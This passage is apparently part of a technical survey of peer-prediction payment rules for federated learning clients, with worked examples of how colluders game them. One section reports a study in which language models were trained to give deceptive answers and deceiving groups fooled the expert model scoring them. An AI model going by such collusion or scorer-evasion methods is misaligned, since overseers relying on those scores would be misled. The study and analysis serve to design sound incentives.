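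A fifth set of players received a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction can do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic reporting. However, the players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the difference may not be due to pay alone. Looking at a sweet also takes no effort, so the experiment tested honesty but not willingness to work. Flat pay would give a federated client no reason to train. The results under the first two rules are still strong evidence that strangers can find a profitable shared answer within 20 rounds without discussing it.

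Evidence for the Bayesian Truth Serum was more favourable, though it came from a one-off survey. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which John and colleagues asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. More of them admitted doing so when their reward was calculated with the serum.

### The logarithmic score for language models

In 2026 the logarithmic score came back into use with language models as the participants. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, measure how much one model's answer helps a separate model, the expert, to predict another model's answer to the same question. If participant s answers Aₛ and participant t answers Aₜ, expert j adds to the score of s

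ln Prⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Prⱼ(Aₜ).

The second term is the expert's prediction without seeing Aₛ. Subtracting it changes the ranking of the equilibria in the photo example. Honest clients now average 0.07. Clients who always answer A earn nothing if the expert's predictions have adjusted to this behaviour, because it then predicts A with certainty whether or not it sees Aₛ. But if its predictions still assumed honest reports, these clients would earn 0.31 per photo. The repair therefore depends on the expert's predictions reflecting how participants behave. Qiu and colleagues give the expert a few earlier answers from both participants before each prediction.

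Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The second theorem lets beliefs differ, provided that they are independent draws from one population of beliefs and do not differ without limit. It guarantees only that a participant deviating alone can gain no more than a small amount ε, and it needs this many participants and this many experts:

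16(I₀ + L₀) / ε · ln((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ).

Here I₀ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be related, L₀ limits how far beliefs can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts.

In the main experiment, four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model answered 37,079 questions from 85 fields, and a 135-million-parameter expert model scored the answers. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then recovered most of the loss by training it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, without using known correct answers. This worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

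Small experts often did better than large ones. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 500 million parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it is given, so a false answer harms its predictions more. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, which a federation without a labelled test set cannot do. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across fields of mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

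Neither theorem covers collusion. In groups of four, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave deceptive participants the higher scores once they made up half the group. An expert with 360 million parameters still scored the honest participants higher when the group was evenly split, but gave mixed results against three deceivers. The deceivers were each told to give false but convincing answers, but they had not agreed on what to say, so a coalition with a common answer would be a harder test.

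## Subtracting chance agreement across many tasks, 2013 to 2020

The subtraction in the logarithmic score needs an expert model whose predictions keep up with the clients' behaviour. If clients label many photos, their own reports can replace the expert model. Two clients who always answer A agree as often on two different photos as on the same photo, a pattern that honest labelling would not produce. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, based a payment rule on this observation for tasks with two possible answers.

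### Bonus and penalty tasks

Suppose clients 1 and 2 have both labelled photo 10. Client 1 has also labelled photo 20, and client 2 has also labelled photo 30. Photo 10 is the bonus task and the other two are penalty tasks. Each client earns

(1 if their labels for photo 10 match) − (1 if client 1's label for photo 20 matches client 2's label for photo 30).

In the running example, the labels are balanced and clients are right 80% of the time. Honest clients match on the bonus photo with probability 0.68. Their labels for two different photos match with probability 0.50, because the photos are independent. They earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per bonus photo on average, before the cost of training. Clients that always answer A earn 1 − 1 = 0, and clients that toss coins average 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A client that guesses while its peer works honestly also averages zero.

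Training is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.18, the same limit as under output agreement. But under output agreement, raising the payments also made the constant answer more attractive. Here, multiplying the payments by M raises the gain from training to 0.18M while the constant answer still earns zero, so a large enough M covers any cost of training without rewarding parties that don't train.

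The rule also copes with the medical scans, 90% of which are healthy (type A). A client that has seen B still expects its peer to report A with probability 0.62. But peers report A on 74% of all scans, so answering A adds 0.62 to the expected bonus and 0.74 to the expected penalty, a net loss of 0.12. Answering B adds 0.38 and 0.26, a net gain of 0.12. Honest reporting is an equilibrium again, although it earns only 0.065 per scan. In general, if two clients are right with probabilities p and q, and a fraction a of the items are of type A, each client earns on average

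2 · (2p − 1) · (2q − 1) · a · (1 − a).

For equally accurate clients, Dasgupta and Ghosh print this formula without the factor of 2, but an earlier step in their derivation agrees with the version that includes it. With balanced labels and a peer that is right 80% of the time, a client earns 0.24 per photo if it is right 90% of the time and 0.06 if it is right 60% of the time. The rule rewards better training, but the rewards are small when nearly all items are of one type.

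Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium even if clients differ in accuracy and may work on some tasks but not others. Every client must be able to do better than guessing, each of its tasks must count equally often towards penalties, and it must not know which tasks have the less accurate peers. If the tasks also look alike beforehand, no other equilibrium gives any client a higher reward. One gives the same reward as honest reporting, with every client training and then reporting the opposite of what it found, but Dasgupta and Ghosh thought this unlikely in practice.

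The equilibria without effort still exist, but clients earn nothing in them and they are harder to reach. Suppose training costs 0.1 and a fraction q of the peers always answer A. An honest client earns 0.18(1 − q) − 0.1 and an idle one earns 0. Idleness becomes the better choice once q passes about 44%, compared with 12% under output agreement. Doubling the payments raises this threshold to 72%.

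Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that any share of trustworthy clients, however small, can remove the idle equilibria, provided the organiser can raise payments as far as necessary. The organiser does not have to know which clients are trustworthy. If 5% of peers are trustworthy and the rest are idle, a client that starts training earns only 0.009 per photo, so the organiser must multiply payments by more than 11 to cover a cost of 0.1. At those payments, once everyone works, each client collects about 2 per photo, about 20 times its cost.

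Clients must not know in advance which photos will serve as penalty tasks. Two clients who knew could agree on every bonus photo and disagree on every penalty pair, earning 1 each time. The organiser or the smart contract must therefore draw the penalty tasks at random after the clients have committed to their labels.

### The delta matrix

Rewarding exact matches can fail when there are more than two labels. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, explained why by means of a table they called the delta matrix. If Z₁ and Z₂ are two clients' signals for the same task, the entry for signals a and b is

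Δ(a, b) = P(Z₁ = a, Z₂ = b) − P(Z₁ = a) · P(Z₂ = b).

The entry is positive if the two signals occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often. In the running example, both clients see A with probability 0.34, while chance would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Δ(A, A) = 0.09. Every row and column of the matrix adds up to zero. In row a, for example, the joint probabilities and the products both add up to P(Z₁ = a).

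The expected payment follows directly from this matrix. Let S(r, s) be the score for a pair of reports r and s, and let the payment be the score on the bonus task minus the score on the penalty tasks. Client 1 reports f(a) after seeing a, and client 2 reports g(b) after seeing b. On the bonus task, both signals come from the same photo, so the expected score is

Σ P(Z₁ = a, Z₂ = b) · S(f(a), g(b)).

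On the penalty tasks, the signals come from different photos and are independent, so the expected score is

Σ P(Z₁ = a) · P(Z₂ = b) · S(f(a), g(b)).

Subtracting the second sum from the first gives

E(f, g) = Σ Δ(a, b) · S(f(a), g(b)).

The reward for a randomised strategy is a weighted average of the rewards for deterministic ones, so we need to compare only the deterministic ones. If S is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, honest clients earn the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 in the running example.

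Suppose the public set contains cats, dogs and wolves in equal numbers. Trained clients always recognise cats, but they mistake dogs for wolves 40% of the time, and wolves for dogs equally often. The delta matrix is then as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.222 | −0.111 | −0.111 |
| Dog | −0.111 | +0.062 | +0.049 |
| Wolf | −0.111 | +0.049 | +0.062 |

Honest clients earn the sum of the diagonal, about 0.35. If both clients instead report "dog" whenever their model returns "dog" or "wolf", they also collect the two entries of 0.049 and earn 0.44. Merging the two labels therefore earns more than honest reporting, but it leaves no photo labelled "wolf".

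Shnayder and colleagues call signals categorical if every diagonal entry is positive and every other entry is negative. They proved that exact matching is then **strongly truthful**, meaning that honest reporting earns a higher reward than any other pair of strategies, except that it ties if both clients apply the same relabelling. The condition often fails in practice. They checked 325,523 peer assessments of students' work on 104 questions from online courses. The signals were categorical for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more, because neighbouring grades tend to occur together, much as "dog" and "wolf" do.

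### Correlated Agreement

The rule that Shnayder and colleagues proposed instead, Correlated Agreement (CA), keeps the bonus and penalty tasks but changes the score to

S(a, b) = 1 if Δ(a, b) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Under Correlated Agreement (CA), a report of "dog" counts as agreeing with a report of "wolf", so clients no longer gain by merging the two labels. With two labels and clients who do better than guessing, CA is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

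No strategy earns more than honest reporting. Honest clients receive a score of 1 on exactly the positive entries of the delta matrix, so they earn the sum of those entries. Any other strategy also gives each entry a score of 0 or 1, and no selection of entries has a larger sum than the positive ones.

Uninformed strategies earn zero because the columns of the matrix add up to zero. If client 1 reports r whatever it sees, the score S(r, g(b)) does not depend on client 1's signal a, so

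E = Σ over b [S(r, g(b)) · Σ over a Δ(a, b)] = Σ over b [S(r, g(b)) · 0] = 0.

This holds whatever client 2 does, and for any score table. Tossing a coin between labels also earns zero, as an average of zeros.

Together, these results make CA **informed truthful**, meaning that no pair of strategies pays more than mutual honesty, and any pair in which at least one client is uninformed pays strictly less. Witt and colleagues use the term for the first condition alone. Even a flat payment would satisfy that condition, so it is the second that gives a client a reason to train.

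The guarantee allows other informed strategies to earn as much as honest reporting. In the animal example, CA pays 0.44 whether the clients report honestly or merge dogs and wolves into one label. Shnayder and colleagues treat effort as all or nothing, so in their model a client that has trained has no reason to merge labels. But if learning to tell cats from other animals takes less effort than learning all three labels, a client does better to learn only that distinction. CA can also pay the full reward for flipped labels, a weakness that later work on federated learning tried to remove.

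Ties like the dog-and-wolf one arise when two rows or two columns of the delta matrix have the same pattern of signs. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) confirms that without such rows or columns, honesty is strictly the best reply to an honest peer. About half of the 104 course questions met this condition. With grades from one to five, for example, one grader's 1 might correlate positively with another's 1 and 2, and a 2 with 1, 2 and 3, so CA can distinguish the grades even though their patterns overlap.

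Shnayder and colleagues proved that for some delta matrices, including the one for cats, dogs and wolves, no fixed score table makes the bonus-and-penalty method strongly truthful, even if the organiser knows every entry of the matrix exactly.

CA requires only the signs of the entries. Clients may therefore differ in accuracy, provided that the signs are the same for every pair. If the organiser does not know the signs, it can estimate them from the reports. It splits the tasks at random into two halves and scores each half with the signs found in the other, so that a client's reports on a task cannot change how that task is scored. Honesty remains the best choice up to a small error ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of tasks is of the order of

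n³ · log(1/δ) / ε²,

where n is the number of labels. Going from two labels to ten multiplies this number by 125. Clients also cannot gain by steering the estimate, because no combination of strategies and score table earns more than honesty does with the correct signs.

### The peer truth serum for crowdsourcing

Another way to handle more than two labels is to pay more for matches on uncommon ones. An earlier rule by Jurca and Faltings, the peer truth serum, paid 1/R(x) for a match on answer x, where R(x) was a publicly known estimate of how common x is. Under this rule, clients can earn more by agreeing to always report the rarest answer. With the medical scans, honest clients report B 26% of the time, so a group that always answered B would earn 3.85 per scan, compared with 1.17 for honest clients.

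Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, closed this loophole by calculating R from the clients' own reports. For each report x, the organiser counts how often x occurs among all reports on all tasks, leaving out the client's own. The client then earns

α · (1/R(x) − 1) if a randomly chosen peer also reported x for the task, and −α otherwise,

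where α is a positive constant that sets the scale. With α = 1 and balanced labels, a match pays 1 and a mismatch costs 1, so honest clients earn 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. This is the same as output agreement with a fine for mismatches, but only while clients are honest. If they all answer A, R(A) rises to 1 and each match pays 1/1 − 1 = 0.

A client that guesses x without looking at the photo matches its peer with probability R(x), and so expects

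R(x) · (1/R(x) − 1) − (1 − R(x)) = 0.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium under the **self-predicting condition**. In words, seeing x must raise the probability that a peer reports x by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. In symbols,

P(peer sees x | client sees x) / P(x) > P(peer sees y | client sees x) / P(y), for every y other than x.

The client does not have to believe that its answer is the most likely one. In the scan example, a client that has seen B still thinks its peer is more likely to report A, but seeing B has raised the probability of B from 26% to 38% and lowered that of A from 74% to 62%. Reporting B therefore earns 0.48 on average, and reporting A loses 0.17. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the serum as output agreement with this weaker condition instead of the original one.

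The condition is also weaker than requiring signals to be categorical, because it allows an observation to make other answers more likely too. A thermometer reading of 26 degrees makes 25 and 27 more likely, but by less than it makes 26 more likely. In the animal example, a client that has seen a dog raises its estimate of "dog" by a factor of 1.56 and of "wolf" by 1.44. Honest clients earn 1.04 per photo, while clients who merge dogs and wolves earn 1.00, because calling every wolf a dog makes "dog" more common and so lowers the payment for matching on it. The impossibility result for fixed score tables does not apply to the serum, because its payments change with the reports. However, honest clients earn only 0.04 more per photo than those who merge, so a small saving in effort could outweigh the difference.

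These calculations assume enough tasks to measure R accurately. A second version of the rule calculates R from one report drawn from each of n tasks. With n = 2, its expected payment is the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and merging again pays more than honesty. In the animal example, nine photos are enough to guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. If the rarest label makes up 5% of the answers, the rule needs about 100 tasks to tolerate nearly as much overlap as the self-predicting condition allows.

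Radanovic and colleagues also considered how to choose α when nobody knows the cost of training. Clients first state the α they would need. The organiser then sets α so that a chosen share of the requests are above it, and only clients who asked for less than α take part. An idle client has no reason to make a low request, since its expected payment is zero at any α. This works only if payments can be negative, which means collecting a deposit first. If the organiser instead adds α to every payment, an idle client earns α per photo. The auction is also vulnerable to coalitions whose members can pay one another, which is easy with cryptocurrency.

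Radanovic and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation and in a classroom. The simulation used four weeks of hourly air-pollution data for 116 places in Strasbourg, with readings sorted into four levels. Honest sensors earned 6.8 on average, sensors that merged the levels in pairs earned 2.3, and sensors that always reported "low" earned nothing. Sensors that reported at random while the others were honest earned about zero on average, but one of them averaged 26.8 because each sensor stayed in one place and kept performing nearly the same task. When the sensors moved to random places every hour, the highest-earning random reporter earned 3.7, less than any honest sensor.

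In the classroom trial, students marked one another's quizzes for bonus points. On the third quiz, 16 students rewarded by the serum made errors in 6.9% of their marks, compared with 10.5% for 16 students under output agreement and 12.0% for 14 on a flat reward. Both differences were statistically significant, but the second only barely (p = 0.0497). The first two quizzes, which required less marking, showed no significant difference. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 46 students and did not test whether they would collude.

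### Paying for a determinant

Under all three rules, a client's best strategy can still depend on what its peers do. For example, if every peer reports the opposite of what it saw, an honest client loses 0.18 per photo under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and would do better by reporting the opposite too. A more ambitious aim is to make honesty the best choice whatever the peers do.

*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) summarises Kong and Schoenebeck's earlier general approach as paying clients the mutual information between their reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and a client cannot increase it by altering its own reports without knowing the peer's. But the usual formula contains a logarithm, and no fixed number of tasks gives an estimate of it that is right on average. Kong solved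 this in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) by replacing the formula with a determinant.

Let U be the table of probabilities for each pair of reports by two clients on the same task. The determinant-based mutual information is |det U|. For two labels,

det U = P(A, A) · P(B, B) − P(A, B) · P(B, A),

which is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09 for honest clients in the running example. If one client is uninformed, the rows of U are multiples of one another and the determinant is zero.

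Honesty is optimal because determinants multiply. If a client changes its reports according to a strategy F, a table of probabilities, the new determinant is det F · det U. The absolute value of det F is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only if F is a relabelling. For example, a client that swaps its label on a random 10% of the photos has det F = 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.8, whatever its peer does.

The organiser does not know U, so it estimates the determinant from the reports:

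1. It splits the tasks into two groups.
2. For each group, it counts how often each pair of reports occurs, giving the tables M₁ and M₂.
3. It pays each client det M₁ · det M₂, added up over the client's peers.

Each determinant is on average a fixed multiple of det U. Because the groups share no tasks, the product of the two determinants is on average a multiple of (det U)², which is never negative. With two labels and two photos per group, each determinant averages 2 det U, so honest clients earn an average of (2 × 0.09)² ≈ 0.032 for the four photos.

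With C labels, each of the two groups needs at least C tasks, because a smaller group always gives a determinant of zero. The rule therefore needs at least 2C tasks, or 20 for ten labels, but it doesn't require any knowledge of the signals. CA with estimated signs reaches its exact guarantee only as the number of tasks grows without limit.

Kong proved that the rule is informed truthful and **dominantly truthful**. Dominant truthfulness means that honesty maximises a client's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. Honesty must also earn strictly more than any strategy other than a relabelling if there is at least one honest peer whose signals give a non-zero determinant with the client's own. The guarantee covers reporting, not effort. If no peer trains, a client's payment is zero whatever it does, so the client has no reason to train either.

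The drawback of this stronger guarantee is that the rule cannot detect a relabelling. Squaring removes the sign of the determinant, so a client that reverses every label still receives the full reward when all its peers are honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the same client would lose 0.18 per photo.

The payments can also be a poor incentive to train. Suppose there are ten equally common labels and clients are right 80% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other nine labels. The determinant rule then pays them about 0.01% of what it would pay clients who were always right, while exact matching with a penalty pays about 60%. The organiser can scale up the payments, but this also scales up their random variation.

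The rule can also rank clients by quality without an answer key, which is relevant to paying them in proportion to their contributions. If at least three clients are informative and their errors are independent given the truth, the difference between two clients' expected payments is proportional to the difference in how closely their reports track the truth, measured by the squared determinant. However, a client that has reversed its labels ranks as high as an honest one.

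*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) showed that several of the rule's limitations are unavoidable. The results apply to rules that use a fixed number of tasks, pay nothing on average for unrelated reports, and never let a client gain by scrambling its signals, whatever their distribution. With n labels, any such rule that ever pays anything needs at least 2n tasks. With three or more labels, it must also pay zero for some related signals. Suppose the labels are "cat", "dog" and "unclear", and a client sees "unclear" when the photo is equally likely to show either animal. The "unclear" row of U can then be the average of the other two rows, which makes the determinant zero. In the paper's numerical example of such a table, honest clients earn nothing, while exact matching with a penalty would pay them 0.11. If two clients use label sets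 of different sizes, no such rule can pay both of them.

### Assumptions the rules share

The rules depend on three assumptions about tasks, errors and strategies.

**The tasks are interchangeable.** Each photo's pair of signals must come from the same distribution, independently of the other photos, and clients must be unable to tell the photos apart before examining them. Otherwise, the labels for other photos do not show how much agreement to expect by chance on a given photo. Radanovic and colleagues therefore advise using batches of tasks that are very similar on the surface.

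The proof for CA does not assume that clients' errors are independent given the true label, but without this independence a high payment need not indicate accurate labels. Suppose two clients in the running example start from the same pretrained model and make the same mistakes. They match on every photo and each earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, almost three times as much as clients with independent errors, although they are no more accurate.

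**Strategies treat every task alike.** For exact matching and CA, Shnayder and colleagues derive this assumption from the random order in which each client receives the tasks. If client 2's order is random relative to client 1's, a client that switches strategies as it goes down its list earns the same on average as one that mixes those strategies on every task. This derivation requires expected payments to be linear in the probabilities of the report pairs. Expected payments under the determinant rule are not, so Kong had to assume consistent strategies outright. According to Kong's 2026 paper, later work showed that honesty remains a best reply under that rule even for a client that considers all its signals together, as long as the other clients treat every task alike. A random order does not protect a federation whose clients all hold the same numbered photos, since they can choose their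 labels by file number and match every time.

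## Agreement on something cheaper than the true answer, 2016 to 2026

Clients who choose their labels by file number are using a **cheap signal**, something they can all observe with little effort and agree on in place of the true answer. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argued that real evaluators have such signals and that the theory of peer prediction had wrongly left them out. A student who marks an essay can see its length and grammatical mistakes at a glance, and a reviewer can judge a restaurant's decor without eating there.

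Gao and colleagues modelled evaluators who can obtain two signals about each item. One is informative but takes effort. The other takes none, is identical for everyone and, in the simplest case, is unrelated to the item's quality. They pointed out that evaluators who can read an item's description can always make such a signal by hashing the description. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.

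### What colluders earn

Suppose a group of clients answers A when the hash of a photo's file name is even and B when it is odd. Their answers always match on the same photo but only half the time on different photos. When chance agreement is subtracted, clients who always answer A earn nothing, but each colluder earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per photo. Honest clients earn 0.18 and still have to pay for their training. The group also earns more than honest clients under the other rules, as the table shows for the running example with balanced labels and 80% accuracy, before training costs.

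| Rule | Both honest | Both always answer A | Both label by file name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Match minus chance, and Correlated Agreement (CA) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peer truth serum for crowdsourcing (α = 1) | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Determinant rule, for four photos | 0.03 | 0 | 0.25 |

With n equally common labels, Gao and colleagues found that colluders earn 1 − 1/n under the match-minus-chance score, or 0.9 with ten labels. They proved that honest clients always earn less if their signals contain any noise. In the running example, clients who are right 95% of the time would earn about 0.41.

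Colluders do not need to include everyone. Let a fraction λ of the clients label by file name, and let the organiser pair clients at random. A colluder earns 0.5 when it meets another colluder and nothing on average when it meets an honest client, because the hash has no connection with what the photo shows. It therefore averages 0.5λ, while an honest client averages 0.18(1 − λ). Colluders earn more when

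0.5λ > 0.18(1 − λ), or λ > 0.18 / 0.68 ≈ 26.5%.

This threshold comes from the definitions, not from an experiment, and it leaves out the effort colluders save. If training costs 0.1 per photo, the threshold falls to about 12%, the same as for the constant answer under output agreement. Larger payments make the saved effort less important, but they cannot raise the threshold above 26.5% because they also multiply what colluders earn. Larger payments had no such limit against clients who always answer A.

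Copying a public model can be even more profitable, because the model's labels also agree with those of honest clients. Suppose anyone can download a model that labels 70% of the photos correctly, and its errors are independent of the trained clients' errors. A copier earns 0.5 per photo when paired with another copier and 0.12 when paired with an honest client. An honest client paired with another earns 0.18, so training adds only 0.06 when the peer is honest. If training costs 0.1, a client does better by copying, without colluding, even if all the others are honest. Higher payments can make training worthwhile again for a client whose peers all train, but copiers still earn more than honest clients, before costs, once they make up about 14% of the federation.

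*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) considered this more realistic kind of low-effort signal, which gives some information about quality but less than careful work does. The paper suggests that students in a large class might not all choose the same superficial feature of an essay, but could still reach similar marks if each combined several features.

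### Shuffling the tasks

Shnayder and colleagues' proof for CA relies on a random order of tasks to keep two clients from coordinating their strategies. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) strengthened this protection in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*. In a task-dependent strategy, a client's report on one task depends on its signals for other tasks. For example, people taking multiple-choice tests tend to avoid giving the same letter five times in a row.

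CA's guarantee can fail against such strategies. Zhang and Schoenebeck applied its score to two tasks that both clients had answered, and searched by computer through randomly generated signal distributions with three labels. In some of them, a client with an honest peer could gain by misreporting certain pairs of signals. Their remedy changes how the organiser selects tasks:

1. It shuffles each client's tasks independently.
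2. It picks one task that both clients have answered and another that only the peer has answered.
3. It compares the client's report on the shared task, r₁, with the peer's reports on the two tasks, r₂ and r₃, and pays S(r₁, r₂) − S(r₁, r₃).

The client's signals on its other tasks no longer affect its payment, so honesty is a best reply to an honest peer even for a client that considers all its signals together. To ensure that no pair of task-dependent strategies pays more than mutual honesty, Zhang and Schoenebeck also replaced CA's score with one they called matching agreement. It pays 1, 0 or −1, according to the sign of

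Γ(a, b, c) = P(a, b) · P(c) − P(a, c) · P(b),

where a is the client's report, b is the peer's report on the shared task and c is the peer's report on the other task. The sign is positive when a and b are more likely than a and c to come from the same task. Learning these signs from the reports takes a number of tasks of the same order as CA needs.

None of this stops clients who label by file name. Zhang and Schoenebeck explicitly assume that a client's signal contains everything it knows about a task, which rules out low-effort signals. Shuffling the list defeats a plan to answer "yes" at every odd position, but a client can still recognise the photo. In the running example, matching agreement pays honest clients 0.18 on average and file-name colluders 0.5, as before. The method also requires photos that the client has not labelled, so a federation would have to withhold part of the public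 set from each client. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) examines the determinant rule against the same broad class of strategies and keeps the assumption that tasks look alike beforehand.

### Why a better formula is not enough

Gao and colleagues proved that the weakness extends beyond existing rules. Their theorem covers any payment rule that uses only the participants' reports, works for three or more participants and does not require the organiser to know how the participants' signals are distributed. For every such rule, there is a situation where all participants prefer an equilibrium based on a signal that takes little effort to obtain to the honest equilibrium.

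The proof covers any costly signal that the rule can elicit honestly. Suppose clients can also observe, at no cost, a second signal with the same statistical pattern but no connection with the true label. If all clients report the second signal, the organiser receives reports with the same pattern as before and pays the same amounts, so the clients save the cost of training.

The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not that they always arise. Honest work could still earn more if the only signals that took little effort were vague impressions on which clients often disagreed. But file names allow perfect agreement. An organiser that knew how often honest clients agree might suspect a group that never disagrees, but the group could add errors to its labels until it matched the honest rate. In the running example, it would then earn 0.18 per photo without training.

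### Checking a few answers

Gao and colleagues' preferred remedy was to check some reports against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant who marks a few of the essays. In a spot-checking scheme, the organiser obtains a trusted label for a randomly chosen fraction p of the photos. It pays a client an amount M for matching the trusted label on those photos, and a fixed amount W for each of the others, whatever the client reports.

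If trusted labels are always right, an honest client in the running example earns 0.8pM + (1 − p)W − c per photo, where c is the cost of training. A client that labels by file name earns 0.5pM + (1 − p)W. The fixed payment cancels out, and training is worthwhile when

p · M · g > c,

where g is the gain in accuracy over the best answer available without effort, here 0.3. With M = 1 and c = 0.1, the organiser must check more than a third of the photos. With M = 10, it needs to check only about 3.3% of them, or some 330 photos out of 10,000. If clients can copy a public model that is right 70% of the time, g falls to 0.1 and the necessary rate at M = 10 rises to 10%.

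This condition does not involve peers, so clients gain nothing by agreeing on a label among themselves. Honest work is the best choice whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues had already used such a scheme for peer grading in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well.

It might seem wasteful to pay a fixed amount for the unchecked photos when a peer-prediction rule could give clients a further reason to work. Gao and colleagues showed that adding such a rule can increase the number of checks required. In the running example, suppose the organiser pays the match-minus-chance score on unchecked photos, again with M = 1 and c = 0.1. For honest work to pay more than a shared file-name label, the gain on checked photos must outweigh the loss on unchecked ones:

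0.3p − (0.5 − 0.18)(1 − p) > 0.1.

This requires checking about 68% of the photos, twice the rate for spot checks alone. If all payments are ten times as large, the rate falls only to about 53%, while spot checks alone would need 3.3%. Peer prediction rewards clients for agreeing with the group, so once the group has settled on the file name, the spot checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the cost of training.

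Gao and colleagues proved that peer prediction never reduces the number of checks if, when nothing is checked and effort is free, the effortless equilibrium pays at least as much as the honest one. They showed that this condition holds for output agreement, CA, an earlier peer truth serum and several rules that also require forecasts. For the forecasting rules, they assumed a scoring rule that treats all labels alike.

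The comparison depends on what the organiser wants. Gao and colleagues require honest work to be the best-paid equilibrium, or the effortless equilibrium not to exist. If honest work only had to be one equilibrium among several, the match-minus-chance score would need no checks in this example, because 0.18 already exceeds the training cost of 0.1. The stronger requirement is reasonable in a federation where every client can read the same file names and discuss them.

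Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reached a more favourable view of peer prediction by asking how much money it takes to motivate a given effort. They express a rule's performance as the share of tasks that an organiser would have to check to do equally well. A value of 0.5 means that the rule is as good as checking half the tasks against the truth. One way of calculating it uses the rule's sensitivity,

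(increase in a worker's average score per unit of extra effort) / (standard deviation of the score).

This ratio matters because random variation can hide the benefit of effort. The simulated organiser ran a tournament that paid each worker according to how many others it outscored.

The simulation had 50 workers and 500 tasks with four possible answers. Each worker did 50 tasks, with five workers assigned to each task. Workers at full effort were as accurate as those in data from Mechanical Turk, between 67% and 87% depending on the true answer, and workers at no effort labelled at random. At an effort level of 0.6 out of 1, CA did slightly worse than checking half the tasks, while output agreement and the peer truth serum did better than checking 60% of them. The determinant rule did poorly because its scores varied so much. Xu and colleagues concluded that their results "refute, or at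 least qualify" the claim in the 2016 subtitle.

The simulated workers always report the signals they obtain, and those who make no effort produce independent random labels. They have no low-effort signal to share, and they never agree on a constant answer. Output agreement can therefore rank near the top even though it pays colluders in full. The simulation shows that peer comparison can save money when workers do not collude, but it does not answer the objection about low-effort signals.

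Spot checks also require a decentralised federation to find someone to supply trusted labels for the checked photos. The organiser doesn't need to keep a test set secret, because a smart contract can draw the photos after the clients have committed to their reports. Everyone can then see the resulting labels and payments. Clients still have to trust the labeller, but this role is much smaller than running a central server.

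### Paying only for what a cheap signal leaves out

Even without trusted labels, the organiser may know which low-effort signals the clients are likely to use. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, proposed paying for the information a report adds beyond those signals. They assume that anyone who obtains the high-effort signal also knows the low-effort ones. For instance, someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa can also guess that most people will say Florida.

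Their rule arranges signals in levels, from cheap to costly, and pays a client

Σ over levels m of αₘ · I(client's signals ; peer's signal at level m | peer's signals at lower levels).

Here I is mutual information, the vertical bar means "given", and αₘ is a weight the organiser chooses for each level. Information from the client about a peer's higher-effort signal counts only to the extent that the peer's lower-effort signals do not already provide it.

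Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate this with essays whose quality and writing style are both good 40% of the time and both bad 40% of the time. Graders always perceive length correctly, but judge writing style correctly 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. A grader who looks only at length and style shares 0.919 units of information with a peer who examines everything. A grader who also judges quality shares 0.9305, so paying for all shared information would give the careful grader only about 1% more. Given the peer's signals about length and style, the careful grader has 0.0115 units of information about the peer's quality signal, 2.8 times the superficial grader's 0.0041.

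Because these amounts are so small, the organiser needs very unequal weights. In the example, the cheapest way to get two graders to judge quality weights quality at about 424, style at 0.56 and length at almost zero. A weight as large as 424 also magnifies any error in estimating the information from a limited number of reports.

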